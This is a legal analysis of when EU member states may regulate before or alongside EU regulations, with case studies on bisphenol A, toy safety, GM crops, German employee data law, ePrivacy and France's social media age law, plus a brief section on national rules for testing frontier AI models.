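The argument that an EU regulation pre-empts national law from its entry into force starts with the treaty's word "exercised". Passing a regulation looks like an exercise of the EU's power, whatever date the regulation sets for its duties. That date can itself be part of what the legislators agreed. If the Parliament and the Council gave manufacturers three years to redesign a product, a national law that demanded the new design after six months would undo that decision. The Tymen case offers some support, since the British net rule was unlawful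 even though it mostly anticipated the Commission's proposal by two months. But the comparison is loose, because Britain no longer had any power of its own over fisheries and had ignored a formal objection.

One view is that member states keep their power to regulate until an EU regulation applies. Its supporters can cite the protocol on shared competence, which limits pre-emption to the elements that an EU act governs. A regulation that does not yet bind anyone arguably governs nobody's conduct. Primacy does not help a company challenging a national rule either, because a court has no applicable EU duty to put in that rule's place. And if a state may regulate early while a directive is pending, it seems odd that it should lose all power to do so when the EU chooses a regulation instead. A directive, however, invites national legislation, while a regulation mostly replaces it.

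The General Data Protection Regulation suggests that existing national laws, at least, can remain valid after an EU regulation enters into force. It became law in 2016 but replaced the 1995 directive only when it began to apply in May 2018, so national laws based on that directive continued to protect people in the meantime. This is weaker evidence about new national laws, which a regulation may block while leaving existing ones in force, a distinction the fisheries judgment made.

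Pre-emption therefore depends largely on the text of each regulation. Some contain an article that forbids national restrictions on products that comply with the regulation. Until that article applies, it is a poor basis for blocking a national rule. The case for pre-emption is much stronger if the article already applies but the duties on companies do not. In either case, the duty of sincere cooperation would at least rule out a national law that made the EU rules seriously harder to put into effect.

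A government that wanted to act in the interval would have the strongest legal case for a temporary law that copied the coming EU duty and expired when that duty began to apply. Companies would have to comply sooner, but they would not have to do the work twice. A permanent law with a different testing method would be much easier to challenge, because it would push manufacturers to buy equipment they would soon have to replace. The uncertainty lasts longer when the EU postpones the date of application, as it has for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems.

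The speed of litigation also matters. The Commission brought its action against the United Kingdom on 13 November 1979 and won almost 18 months later, when the new net rules had been in force for 22 months. At that pace, a temporary law could run for most of a two-year interval before the Court of Justice ruled on it. But a company that did not want to comply could, like Tymen, contest the national rule as soon as a prosecutor tried to use it, without waiting for the Commission.

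## Product safety: bisphenol A, toys and genetically modified crops

A member state that legislates before an EU rule applies takes a legal risk. EU product law offers two ways to reduce it. The state can restrict a product at once under a safeguard clause and justify the restriction afterwards, or it can ask the Commission for a derogation under Article 114 TFEU, but then it has to wait for the answer.

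### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make polycarbonate, the hard, clear plastic once common in baby bottles, and the epoxy coatings in many food cans. Small amounts can pass into food, especially when heated. Some animal studies have linked BPA to changes in the brain and the immune system. In 2010 EU law authorised BPA in food plastics if the amount passing into food stayed within a set limit, so a member state could not ordinarily ban a bottle that met it.

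The exception was Article 18 of Regulation 1935/2004, the EU's general law on materials that touch food. This safeguard clause lets a member state immediately restrict a material on its own territory if new information, or a reassessment of existing information, gives it detailed grounds for concluding that the material endangers health even though it complies with EU rules. The state must inform the Commission and the other member states and give its reasons. The restriction can stay until the Commission amends the EU rule or declines to.

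Denmark invoked the clause on 29 March 2010 and banned BPA in plastics that touch food for children up to the age of three. A week earlier, its National Food Institute had reviewed a study of how low doses of BPA affected the nervous system and behaviour of newborn rats. A French law of 30 June suspended the manufacture and sale of baby bottles containing BPA. By November, no other EU country had acted alone (Medical Xpress, 2010).

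The Commission consulted the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, the day after it heard from Denmark. In September EFSA's expert panel concluded that no new study justified changing the tolerable daily intake of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. One panel member disagreed, arguing that some studies raised doubts that this limit might not account for.

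The Commission banned the bottles anyway. In the preamble to *Commission Directive 2011/8/EU* (2011), it relied on the precautionary principle, which permits protective measures while the science is uncertain. Infants may have been more vulnerable than adults, bottles made of glass and other plastics were already on sale, and manufacturers were voluntarily replacing the old ones. The ban applied to manufacture from 1 March 2011 and to sale from 1 June, 14 months after Denmark's measure and 11 months after the French law. As with olive oil, the Commission could adopt the rule itself, here with the backing of a committee of national experts.

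A French law of December 2012 then extended the ban to all packaging and utensils that touch food, from January 2013 for products meant for children under three and from January 2015 for everything else. France had more legal room to act on can coatings than on bottles, because the EU had no specific limit on BPA in can coatings until 2018. Where specific EU rules are missing, Regulation 1935/2004 lets member states keep or adopt their own, as long as these respect the treaty's rules on free trade. The ban had a weaker legal basis for plastics, which the EU had already regulated. In 2015 France's Constitutional Council struck down the ban on making and exporting the containers, because other countries still allowed their sale and the ban could not change that.

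EFSA revised its assessment of bisphenol A before EU law changed. In 2015 it lowered the tolerable intake to a provisional 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, but still found no health risk from ordinary exposure. In April 2023 it cut the figure to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower than in 2015 and 250,000 times lower than in 2010, and concluded that many people in Europe exceeded it. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disputed the method and set a safe level a thousand times higher than EFSA's. The German figure is still far below the one that applied when Denmark acted.

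EFSA's report led to a general ban on bisphenol A that took effect on 20 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU prohibition on the use and trade of Bisphenol A* (2025). The ban's main effects come later because *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024), as amended in February 2026, gives manufacturers time to adapt.

| Products | National ban applies | EU ban takes full effect for new products | Interval |
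|---|---|---|---|
| Baby bottles | Denmark, March 2010 | 1 June 2011 | 14 months |
| Most food containers and utensils | France, January 2015 | 20 July 2026 | 11½ years |
| Packaging for preserved fruit, vegetables and fish | France, January 2015 | 20 January 2028 | 13 years |

Canners may fill packaging bought before these deadlines for another year, and shops may sell the filled cans until stocks run out. The EU also allows BPA in the linings of very large tanks and in certain filters. France makes no such exceptions, according to *Ban on bisphenol A and other bisphenols in materials and articles*, a page by INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks.

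The EU limits on BPA in plastics still applied elsewhere during those years, but they rested on a risk estimate that EFSA later abandoned. Most other governments did not follow France, though they had much the same freedom to act on can coatings. Their inaction was not unreasonable at the time, given EFSA's findings in 2010 and 2015. The state of the evidence explains the length of the gap better than pre-emption does.

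### Keeping an old rule and introducing a new one

Article 114(10) TFEU requires EU harmonising laws to include a safeguard clause "in appropriate cases". The clause can let member states take only provisional measures, for non-economic reasons and under EU control. A member state that wants a stricter rule for longer, or has no safeguard clause to use, has to apply for a derogation.

The conditions depend on when the national rule was made. Article 114(4) covers rules that a state already has when the EU harmonises the subject. The state can defend such a rule on the grounds listed in Article 36 TFEU, which include human health and public security, or as protection of the environment or the working environment. Article 114(5), which covers rules that a state wants to introduce afterwards, is much stricter. The state needs new scientific evidence relating to the environment or the working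 environment, and it must have a problem specific to it that arose after the EU measure.

Suppose the EU harmonises the rules on flame retardants in sofas. A country that has banned one of these chemicals for ten years may ask to keep its ban because it considers the health risk more serious than the EU does. Another country that wants to introduce the same ban a year after harmonisation cannot rely on health as such. It would need new evidence about, say, river pollution or exposure in furniture factories, and would have to explain why the problem is specific to that country.

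The EU's lower court, then called the Court of First Instance and now the General Court, explained this difference in *Land Oberoesterreich v Commission* (2005). When EU lawmakers harmonise rules, they know the existing national rules and can take them into account. They cannot do this for national rules that do not yet exist, so new ones are more likely to undermine the agreed EU rules.

Under Article 114(6), the Commission has six months to approve or reject either kind of rule. It checks whether the rule discriminates arbitrarily, is a disguised restriction on trade or obstructs the internal market. If it does not decide in time, the rule counts as approved. It can extend the deadline by up to six months for a complex case, but only if there is no danger to human health.

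The state may not apply the rule while it waits. It has no right to be heard after making its request, even if the Commission obtains an expert opinion against it, so a ministry has to put its full case in the original notification. If the Commission approves the national rule, Article 114(7) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* requires it to examine immediately whether the EU rule should change.

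| | Safeguard clause in Regulation 1935/2004 | Keeping an old rule, Article 114(4) | Introducing a new rule, Article 114(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted grounds | Human health | Article 36 grounds such as health and public security, the environment, the working environment | The environment and the working environment |
| Evidence | New information, or a reassessment of old information | Proof of better protection, which need not be new | New scientific evidence |
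| Must the problem be specific to the state? | No | No | Yes |
| When the rule can apply | Immediately | After approval or a missed deadline | After approval or a missed deadline |

### Nitrites: Denmark wins on an old rule

Nitrites and nitrates preserve meat and hold back the bacteria that cause botulism, but they can also cause cancer. Denmark had stricter limits on them than the EU's 1995 food additives directive, which it had voted against. It asked the Commission to let it keep those limits and its rules on sulphites, which are used to preserve wine and dried fruit. The Commission refused in 1999, and Denmark went to court.

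Denmark won its case on nitrites and nitrates in 2003 but lost on sulphites. According to the European Court of Justice's press release, *The Court annuls the Commission's decision refusing authorisation for Danish provisions* (2003), a state that keeps an existing national rule need not show new evidence or a problem specific to that state. Health risks are uncertain, so a government may legitimately assess them differently from EU lawmakers. The state must still prove that its rule protects health better than the EU's and goes no further than necessary.

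The Commission lost because it had not taken sufficient account of a 1995 opinion by the EU's scientific committee, which questioned the amounts of nitrite that the directive allowed. For sulphites, the committee's advice supported the EU limits. The two results depended more on whether the EU's scientists shared Denmark's doubts than on Denmark's own evidence.

Denmark's success was not permanent. It notified its nitrite rules again, and the Commission received the notification on 23 November 2007. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 May 2008* (2008) approved the rules, at first for two years, on the last day of the six-month deadline. States still use this route, and the Commission published another request in January 2024, in the European Commission's *Notification pursuant to Article 114, paragraph 4* (2024).

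### Toys: Germany fails to prove its rule is safer

Germany also wanted to keep an old rule after the EU adopted a toy safety directive in 2009 with new limits for lead, barium, antimony, arsenic and mercury. It thought the EU's previous limits, which were still in German law, protected children better. Germany applied for a derogation on 20 January 2011, and the European Commission answered more than 13 months later in its *Commission Decision of 1 March 2012* (2012). A government may therefore wait more than a year for a decision after applying.

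The Commission rejected the German limits for antimony, arsenic and mercury. It approved those for lead and barium only until 21 July 2013 at the latest, one day after the new EU limits were due to start. In *When time limits result in a prohibition*, Sanchez-Graells reads the judgment that followed as stopping the Commission from presenting a refusal as a temporary approval.

Germany sued, and the General Court's president let it keep all five limits until the court ruled, according to Agence Europe's *Toy heavy metal value limits temporarily allowed* (2013). In 2014 the General Court annulled the decision on lead because it was contradictory. It did not rule on barium, because the Commission had since changed the EU limit. Germany lost on the other three metals, and lost again on appeal in July 2015.

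Germany lost because it had not proved that its limits were safer, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court, in line with the General Court, confirms the Commission's ban* (2015) explains. This was difficult to prove because Germany's older limits concerned how much metal a child's body would absorb, while the EU's new ones concerned how much would come out of the toy. The Court confirmed the principle from the Danish case, so Germany was entitled to disagree with the EU about the risk, but it still needed a convincing comparison of the two sets of limits.

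### Upper Austria: a new rule without a local problem

The Austrian region of Upper Austria drafted a law in 2002 to ban growing genetically modified crops and releasing certain genetically modified animals. Austria notified the European Commission of the draft on 13 March 2003. Because the EU had harmonised its rules on the subject in 2001, the ban counted as new and had to pass the stricter test.

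The region presented the ban as a temporary measure that would last three years, until older EU authorisations came up for renewal in October 2006 under stricter criteria. Austria argued that the environment needed more protection in the meantime. The Commission rejected the ban in less than six months, relying on EFSA's finding that Austria had presented no new scientific evidence and no sign of unusual ecosystems in the region.

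The Court of First Instance upheld the refusal in 2005, and the European Court of Justice (2007) dismissed the appeals. Austria had pointed to Upper Austria's small farms and organic producers, but small farms exist in every member state. At the hearing, the applicants could not say whether anyone had recorded modified organisms in the region. The court held that the precautionary principle was irrelevant, because a request that fails one condition of Article 114(5) must be refused. It also held that the Commission had not needed to answer the argument about the three-year bridge.

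EU law already gave Upper Austria's fields some protection. Every genetically modified crop needed a risk assessment and written consent before it could go on sale. A safeguard clause in the EU directive also let a member state provisionally ban an authorised crop on the basis of new information. Member states had already imposed nine bans under an earlier version of this clause. But the clause applied only to individual products, so it could not support a general ban on modified crops.

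The region's aim became achievable only when the EU changed its law in March 2015, twelve years after Austria's notification. The new directive lets member states restrict or ban the cultivation of modified crops on their territory for reasons such as land use and farming policy.

### Could a rule on frontier AI qualify?

A member state that wants developers to test frontier models more thoroughly than the AI Act requires needs a derogation only if the Act governs the point. If it does, the state would almost certainly have to meet the stricter conditions for new rules, since no national parliament appears to have required such tests before the EU adopted the Act in June 2024. A government that had passed a testing law in 2022 could have asked to keep it on grounds of public security, but shelving the law until the Act was ready removed that option.

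The condition of new scientific evidence would be the easiest to meet. Researchers have tested many more capable models since June 2024, and those results were not available when the Act was written. But the evidence must relate to the environment or the working environment, so evidence that a model helps criminals break into banks would not count.

The government could answer that the environment is a broad concept in EU law, since Article 191 TFEU includes protecting human health among the aims of environmental policy. A rule on models that help someone release a toxin or pathogen, or disable a sewage works, could plausibly qualify as environmental protection. A general rule against cyberattacks or loss of control would be much harder to justify on that basis.

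The requirement that a problem be specific to one member state is harder to meet. In *Netherlands v Commission* (2007), the Court of First Instance held that a problem is general if it arises in broadly comparable terms across the member states and so lends itself to a common solution. The risks from an AI model that anyone can reach over the internet fit this description closely. The model offers the same help to an attacker in Portugal as to one in Poland, and a testing duty in one country would leave people there exposed to whatever the other 26 allowed. A state therefore has a weaker case for its own rule when the risk is more global, even if the EU's rule is poor.

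That judgment also contains the best counter-argument. The Netherlands wanted to limit soot from new diesel cars to 5 milligrams per kilometre from January 2007, when EU law allowed 25. The Commission had proposed the same limit for the whole EU, but only from September 2009. The Dutch government argued that it could not wait because of the country's dense population, heavy traffic and polluted air.

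The court accepted part of the reasoning. A problem need not exist in one state alone, because local conditions can turn a general danger into a specific problem. The test is whether the EU's common rules can deal adequately with the difficulties in that place. A state may even adopt a limit that the EU is still negotiating, if it shows that the delay causes it particular problems. The Netherlands still lost, because other member states had similar levels of soot.

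The Netherlands won on appeal. In *Kingdom of the Netherlands v Commission of the European Communities* (2008), the European Court of Justice stressed that the Commission must take account of all available new scientific data. It annulled the refusal because the Commission had not done so, as Transport & Environment's *Particle victory* reported. The appeal was decided on the neglected data, so the lower court's reading of "specific" remains useful but less authoritative than a ruling by the higher court would be. The judgment came in November 2008, 22 months after the Dutch limit should have started and ten months before the EU limit began to apply to new types of car.

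The counter-argument for AI is that a capability available worldwide can pose a particular danger in a country with an unusual weakness. For example, a small country might have several chemical plants near its only large city, all running the same control software. If new models could find flaws in that software, the country's exposure would differ from its neighbours', and the problem would have arisen after the Act. The government could also argue that it was unsafe to wait for EU duties that lawmakers had postponed.

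This could support a narrow rule, such as one that bars plant operators from connecting untested AI agents to safety controls. It is a much weaker basis for requiring tests of every frontier model before release, because a model would be equally capable in every other member state. The government would also need documented flaws rather than a general fear of what models might do. Upper Austria made the mistake of relying on such a fear about genetically modified crops.

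Safeguard clauses are better suited to risks that are the same in every country. To ban BPA in baby bottles, Denmark needed a reasoned case that the material was dangerous, but did not have to show that the risk was specific to Denmark. Its ban applied while the Commission examined the evidence. Whether a government could do the same with a dangerous AI model depends on the AI Act's procedures for risky systems.

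## Data protection: employee data and electronic communications

Governments that choose to wait for EU law rarely say so in writing, but the parties forming a new German government did in their coalition agreement of late 2013. They agreed to pass a national law on employees' personal data only if the EU took too long to adopt the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and Germany still has no such law.

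### Screened railway staff and an unpopular bill

The idea was more than 20 years old by 2013. In the late 1980s the labour minister, Norbert Blüm, said he had a draft law in his drawer, according to *Die Geschichte des Beschäftigtendatenschutzes* (2014) by Brink, then a data protection official in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate.

After 2006 a series of scandals made the matter urgent. The railway company Deutsche Bahn had illegally screened its employees' data, and the supermarket chain Lidl had secretly watched its staff. Parliament responded in 2009 with a single provision, section 32 of the Federal Data Protection Act. It let employers use employees' data where necessary for hiring them or for carrying out or ending their employment. Lawmakers meant it to apply only until the next parliament passed a full act.

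The next government introduced a bill in December 2010, which almost nobody liked. One clause would have let employers search data they already held for signs of crime by their staff. Brink objects that this abandoned the basic data protection rule that data collected for one purpose should not be used for another. Trade unions complained that the bill mainly helped employers.

In January 2013 the governing parties offered amendments that disappointed Germany's data protection authorities (Datenschutzkonferenz, *Beschäftigtendatenschutz nicht abbauen, sondern stärken!*, 2013). By 25 January the government had taken the bill off the interior committee's agenda (Schwäbisches Tagblatt, *Bespitzelung am Arbeitsplatz*, 2013), and it died in committee that spring.

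Neither of two accounts by people who followed the bill at the time mentions EU law as an obstacle, although the Commission had proposed the GDPR a year earlier. In *Entschließung des Bundesrates zum Beschäftigtendatenschutz* (2013), a motion to the chamber of the German states, the government of Baden-Württemberg wrote that the coalition had given up the bill in response to criticism. That government belonged to the opposition camp and had a motive to blame the federal government. Brink blames the lack of any agreement in Germany about what data protection is worth.

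Employees may not have lost much when the bill failed. Baden-Württemberg considered it worse than existing law in many respects and warned that it could legalise constant monitoring of call-centre staff.

### A wait on the record

In April 2014, the new federal government confirmed the policy of waiting for the EU talks when members of parliament asked about employers who look up job applicants on social networks. It replied in *Beschäftigtendatenschutz in sozialen Netzwerken* (2014) that section 32 covered such searches for now. It would write a national law if the EU talks did not finish within a reasonable time, which it did not define.

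In August 2015 the government went further, saying that it could judge which national rules were possible and necessary only once the EU had adopted the GDPR (answer by the Bundesregierung, *Neuregelung des Beschäftigtendatenschutzes*, 2015). Yet in the same answer it explained that the Commission's proposal of January 2012 already let member states regulate employee data within the limits of the regulation. The Council's version of June 2015 kept this power and extended it to collective agreements.

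The government had reason to be cautious. The European Parliament wanted more detailed EU rules on employment, so a German act passed in 2014 might have needed rewriting two years later. But having to rewrite an act is inconvenient and does not make it unlawful. A German law on workplace cameras would not have obstructed the EU's work either, since every draft of the GDPR left room for one.

### Article 88 and the Hesse school case

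Article 88 of the final GDPR contains the power proposed in the drafts. It is an opening clause, a provision in an EU regulation that lets member states add their own rules on a stated point. States may adopt "more specific" rules on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. The rules must include suitable and specific measures to protect employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights, particularly where an employer monitors staff or shares their data within a corporate group. A state must notify the Commission of its rules but does not have to wait for an answer.

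In *Wir brauchen ein Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetz*, Mast and Paschke, members of parliament for the Social Democrats, then in government, called for using the clause to pass a separate employee data protection act before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. Parliament instead carried the core of section 32 over into a new section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The state of Hesse put a nearly identical provision into its own law.

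That provision reached the Court of Justice because of the pandemic. In 2020 Hesse's education ministry let pupils who could not come to school follow lessons by live video, according to the Court's press release, *Live streaming by videoconference of classes in state school education* (2023). Pupils or their parents had to consent, but the ministry did not ask teachers to, because it believed that Hesse's provision on employee data already allowed the streaming. The teachers' staff council disagreed and went to court.

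In Case C-34/21, *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer* (30 March 2023), the Court held that a national rule is not "more specific" under Article 88 of the GDPR if it only repeats the regulation's general conditions. The rule must have content of its own suited to employment and include the protective measures that Article 88 requires. A national court must disregard a rule that fails this test, unless another article of the GDPR supports it. As an example of such support, the law firm Wiggin cites processing that a public authority needs for a task in the public interest, which might cover a school.

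A national law that lets employers use staff data "where necessary for the job" adds nothing to the GDPR, which already lets a company process the data it needs to perform a contract. A law that banned cameras in break rooms and made employers delete warehouse footage within a week would add rules of its own.

The ruling also undermined the federal provision. In slides on the later reform, Cardillo (2025) notes that the wording of section 26 is almost the same as Hesse's, and that Germany's Federal Labour Court found in May 2023 that section 26 no longer applied without restriction. EU law had left Germany free to legislate on employee data, but it disabled much of Germany's existing rule because that rule contained too little. Employees kept their general rights under the GDPR but still lacked clear answers on questions such as how long an employer may keep a recording.

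### Two more governments, no act

After the ruling, the labour and interior ministries tried again to legislate. They published key points for an act with clear rules on common situations, including video surveillance at work (BMAS and BMI 2023). Their full draft, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung eines fairen Umgangs mit Beschäftigtendaten* (BMAS and BMI 2024), followed on 8 October 2024. The governing coalition collapsed about a month later, before the cabinet had adopted the draft.

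The government that took office in May 2025 included an employee-data act in its immediate programme, according to Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2026), a foundation close to the trade unions. The coalition agreement does not mention the subject, as the Bavarian employers' association vbw noted with approval in a letter opposing any such law, *Gesetzentwurf zum Beschäftigtendatenschutz* (2025). In an undated list of projects, *Vorhaben in der 21. Wahlperiode*, the labour ministry (BMAS) still described the bill as being prepared for the cabinet.

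The government's priorities have since moved towards lighter rules. In the Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026), published in July, the coalition promised to use all the room the GDPR leaves to simplify national data protection law. It wants smaller firms to have fewer data protection officers, and it asked unions and employers how companies could introduce new software faster without infringing works councils' rights. The passage on data protection does not mention employees. In November the labour minister presented an employment law bill covering fixed-term contracts, Sunday work in bakeries and the dismissal of high earners. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's report on the bill, *Schweitzer will Arbeitsrecht reformieren* (2026), does not mention employee data.

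In December 2026, more than 17 years after parliament adopted its placeholder, German employers and staff therefore rely on the GDPR, whatever parts of section 26 remain valid, and labour court decisions.

EU law did not forbid a German act on employee data at any time in those years. The 1995 data protection directive relied on national laws, and from 2016 Article 88 of the GDPR expressly allowed more specific rules. The failure of 2013 and the wait until 2016 were both political. The government had an understandable reason to wait, but the inaction since then is harder to excuse.

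EU law limits what a German employee data act may contain, but one of those limits is unclear. The 2013 coalition wanted to allow standards above the European level, but Article 88 of the GDPR refers to "more specific" rules, and lawyers can dispute whether that includes stricter ones. The German skilled-crafts association ZDH argues in *Begrenzung nationaler Regelungen auf europäische Datenschutzvorgaben* (2024) that national rules may only spell out the GDPR and must not raise the level of protection. The AI Act, by contrast, allows national rules that are "more favourable" to workers. The uncertainty over Article 88 is a reason to draft a German act carefully, but not a good reason to go without one.

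The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, could now justify another delay to national rules. It is separate from the regulation that has already amended the AI Act. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights, as Turki reports in *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein* (2026).

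### Whether opening clauses defeat the purpose of a regulation

The GDPR contains dozens of opening clauses and, as critics expected, they have led to different national rules. Children can consent to an online service using their personal data from age 16, unless a member state sets a lower age, which cannot be below 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15, Austria 14 and Belgium 13. An app that serves all four countries has to check ages against four thresholds, although the EU chose a regulation so that companies would have one set of rules.

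In *Berücksichtigung der DSGVO-konformen Harmonisierung bei Neuregelung des Beschäftigtendatenschutzes* (2024), the German digital industry association Bitkom asks lawmakers to avoid separate national rules on employee data. A company that sells shift-planning software across Europe would otherwise have to adapt it to each country's rules on monitoring.

Article 88 of the GDPR exists to let national rules on employee data differ. Employment law varies far more between member states than, for example, the law on customer databases. German works councils have a legal say over technology that monitors staff, while other countries leave more to collective agreements or the courts. A uniform EU rule would have to override these arrangements or be too vague to help anyone. Governments also wanted this freedom. In its 2013 motion, Baden-Württemberg asked the German federal government to make sure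 that the GDPR left as much as possible to national law.

This defence is convincing for employment, where the differences follow from institutions that the EU does not control. It is weaker for the age of consent, since a 14-year-old in Belgium understands an app's privacy terms about as well as one in a neighbouring country. In the Hesse case the Court of Justice took a middle position, accepting that Article 88 allows rules to differ if they include specific safeguards for employees. A state can therefore use the clause to add protection suited to the workplace, but not merely to have its own law.

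### The regulation that never came

Member states waited eight years for a new EU law on electronic communications before the Commission withdrew the proposal. The existing ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of calls and messages. Since a 2009 amendment, it has also required websites to get consent before placing cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser, unless the service cannot work without them.

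In January 2017 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation. It wanted to align the rules with the GDPR and have both laws apply from the same day in May 2018, as *E-Privacy Regulation* by the German data protection commissioner (BfDI) explains. The Council did not agree its position until 10 February 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of ePrivacy Regulation*. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" and considered the text outdated, as Mondaq's *EU Commission announces intention to withdraw AI Liability Directive and ePrivacy Regulation* reports.

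In *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025), the digital rights network EDRi blames powerful industry interests and some member states for the regulation's failure. EDRi had campaigned for the regulation, so it is not neutral, but its account fits the Council's four years of internal negotiation. Governments that wanted the regulation could not save it, because only the Commission can propose an EU law and it may withdraw a proposal until the EU adopts it, as heise online's *EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive* explains.

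The proposal did not stop member states from updating their own laws. In 2021 Germany passed an act on data protection in telecoms and online services, now abbreviated TDDDG. CMS's *ePrivacy Newsletter February 2025* (2025) cites it as an example of the national laws that continue to apply. The act took effect on 1 December 2021 and requires consent for cookies in terms close to the directive's. Member states had until May 2011 to write that requirement into national law. Waiting for the regulation cannot explain the whole ten-year delay, since the Commission proposed it only in 2017.

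Some of the old rules did stay in place. The proposal would have let people give or refuse consent through their browser settings, and it included fines on the scale of the GDPR's. Without it, users continued to click through cookie banners, and each member state kept its own penalties.

The most serious gap concerned messages. The 2002 directive was written for telephone companies, and in 2019 the Court of Justice held, in a dispute between Google and the German telecoms regulator, that Gmail was not an electronic communications service under the EU telecoms law of the time. The directive's duty of confidentiality therefore did not cover webmail of this kind, although the GDPR still protected the personal data in it. The European Electronic Communications Code, a separate directive, closed the gap by widening the definition to include webmail and messaging apps. Member states had to write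 the Code into national law by December 2020. Germany did so a year late, on the same day that its cookie rules took effect.

### The older law underneath

Both waits did limited damage because an older directive stayed in force and national authorities enforced it. The ePrivacy Directive and the national laws based on it continued to apply after the Commission withdrew its proposal, according to Hunton's *European Commission Withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive Proposals*.

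National authorities could impose large fines under the old rules. In December 2020 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million for placing advertising cookies without valid consent. Under the GDPR, it would normally have had to let the authorities in Ireland and Luxembourg take the lead, because the two companies have their European headquarters there. The ePrivacy Directive has no such requirement, so the CNIL could act on its own.

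German employees could also complain to a data protection authority while the government waited. Brink's office in Rhineland-Palatinate received about 50 complaints and enquiries in 2008, its first year overseeing private companies. By 2013 the number had reached 2,000, about a third of which concerned employee data. The office could apply section 32 and the general rules of data protection law, which rested on the 1995 directive. These rules were thin, and Brink argued strongly for better ones, but an employer who spied on staff was still breaking a law that the office could enforce.

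In a field with no earlier EU law, no older rules apply when a proposal is delayed or withdrawn. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive on the same day as the ePrivacy proposal, which left no older EU act written specifically for AI liability. Similarly, when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, no earlier directive required tests for dangerous abilities in AI models and no authority was responsible for checking them, although data protection authorities could act where a model used personal data. A government that waited three years for a law on employee data left its workers with vague rules about cameras and background checks, whereas the same wait for a law on testing models left developers with no duty to test.

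## Online platforms: the French age law that never took effect

Unlike Germany, which shelved a law on employee data that it was free to pass, France passed a law on children's use of social networks. But it let the European Commission decide whether the law would take effect, and more than three years later the law still does not apply.

### What the 2023 law required

Most social networks set their own minimum age of 13, mainly because of a 1998 US law on children's data. The limit barely works in France. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, her report to parliament on her own later bill, Miller (2026) writes that 67% of primary-school pupils were on social networks and that 40% of teenagers admitted giving a false date of birth when they signed up.

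The French Parliament's *LOI no 2023-566 du 7 juillet 2023* (2023) required social networks to refuse to register children under 15 unless a parent agreed, and to seek a parent's permission for accounts that such children already held. Networks had to check ages with tools that met a standard set by Arcom, the French regulator for broadcasting and online media. If a network ignored a formal warning, Arcom could ask a Paris court to order it to comply. The maximum fine was 1% of worldwide turnover.

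Article 7 made the law's entry into force depend on the Commission. The government was to set the date by decree, at most three months after receiving a reply from the Commission that let the government consider the law compatible with EU law. The fines would start one year after that date, and the duty on existing accounts two years after it.

On 14 August 2023 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, wrote to the French government that some of the law's provisions did not comply with EU law. The government never issued the decree. Had Breton approved the law that day, it would have taken effect by mid-November 2023, and fines would have been possible from November 2024. France has therefore lost about two years of enforceable duties so far, rather than the three and a half years since the vote.

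France was partly responsible for the freeze. The Commission objected that EU law pre-empted these duties, but an ordinary French law would have entered into force anyway, and a network that objected would have had to challenge it in court. Because parliament had made this law wait for approval, Breton's letter was enough to stop it, and no judge decided whether he was right.

### The Digital Services Act and the country-of-origin rule

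Two EU laws held back France's law. One was the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on online platforms. Its Article 28 requires platforms open to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy and safety, but it sets no minimum age. According to the preamble, the DSA fully harmonises the rules for online intermediaries, so member states should not add requirements on matters it covers unless it expressly allows them to. The Commission takes the same view.

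The DSA was in force when France passed its law but did not apply to most platforms until February 2024. The Commission did not think this left room for national rules. Its reply of 2 August 2023 about French digital legislation, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2023), already relied on the full harmonisation effect of EU regulations. No court has confirmed the Commission's position on this question, which the fisheries and waste judgments left open.

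The other obstacle was the e-commerce directive of 2000. Under its country-of-origin rule, an online service is subject to the law of the member state where its provider is established, and other member states may not normally restrict the service. Several of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the rule mostly places them under Irish law.

If only the country-of-origin rule applied, France could still impose an age limit on a social network based in Lyon, but it could not do so if the DSA fully harmonises the subject.

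### Google Ireland v KommAustria

Austria tested the country-of-origin rule with a 2021 law against illegal content. The law required Austrian and foreign communication platforms to set up mechanisms for reporting and checking such content, according to the CJEU's *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023). The media regulator, KommAustria, decided that the law covered Google, Meta and TikTok, and their Irish companies challenged this in court.

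Austria relied on Article 3(4) of the e-commerce directive, an exception that lets a state act against "a given information society service" on grounds that include public policy, the protection of minors and public health. On 9 November 2023 the Court of Justice held that the exception does not cover general and abstract measures against a whole category of services. A rule that applies without distinction to every provider in a category is not aimed at a "given" service, according to the law report by ICLR, a publisher of court judgments.

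The exception's procedure supports the same reading. A state must first ask the provider's home state to act, which it can do only if it has identified the provider. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU judgment* explains that the Court also relied on the purpose of the directive, which is based on home-state control and mutual recognition. If Austria could impose its own reporting system on every platform, every other member state could do the same.

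Member states can still act case by case. If France believes that a Dublin-based service is harming children by sending them notifications at night, it must first ask Ireland to deal with the problem. If Ireland does nothing or too little, France must notify Ireland and the Commission of its plans, and may then take a proportionate measure against that one service. In an urgent case, France can act first and notify them afterwards. The rule also applies to online services other than social networks, so a national duty on all online chatbots would probably fail against a provider in another member state for the same reason.

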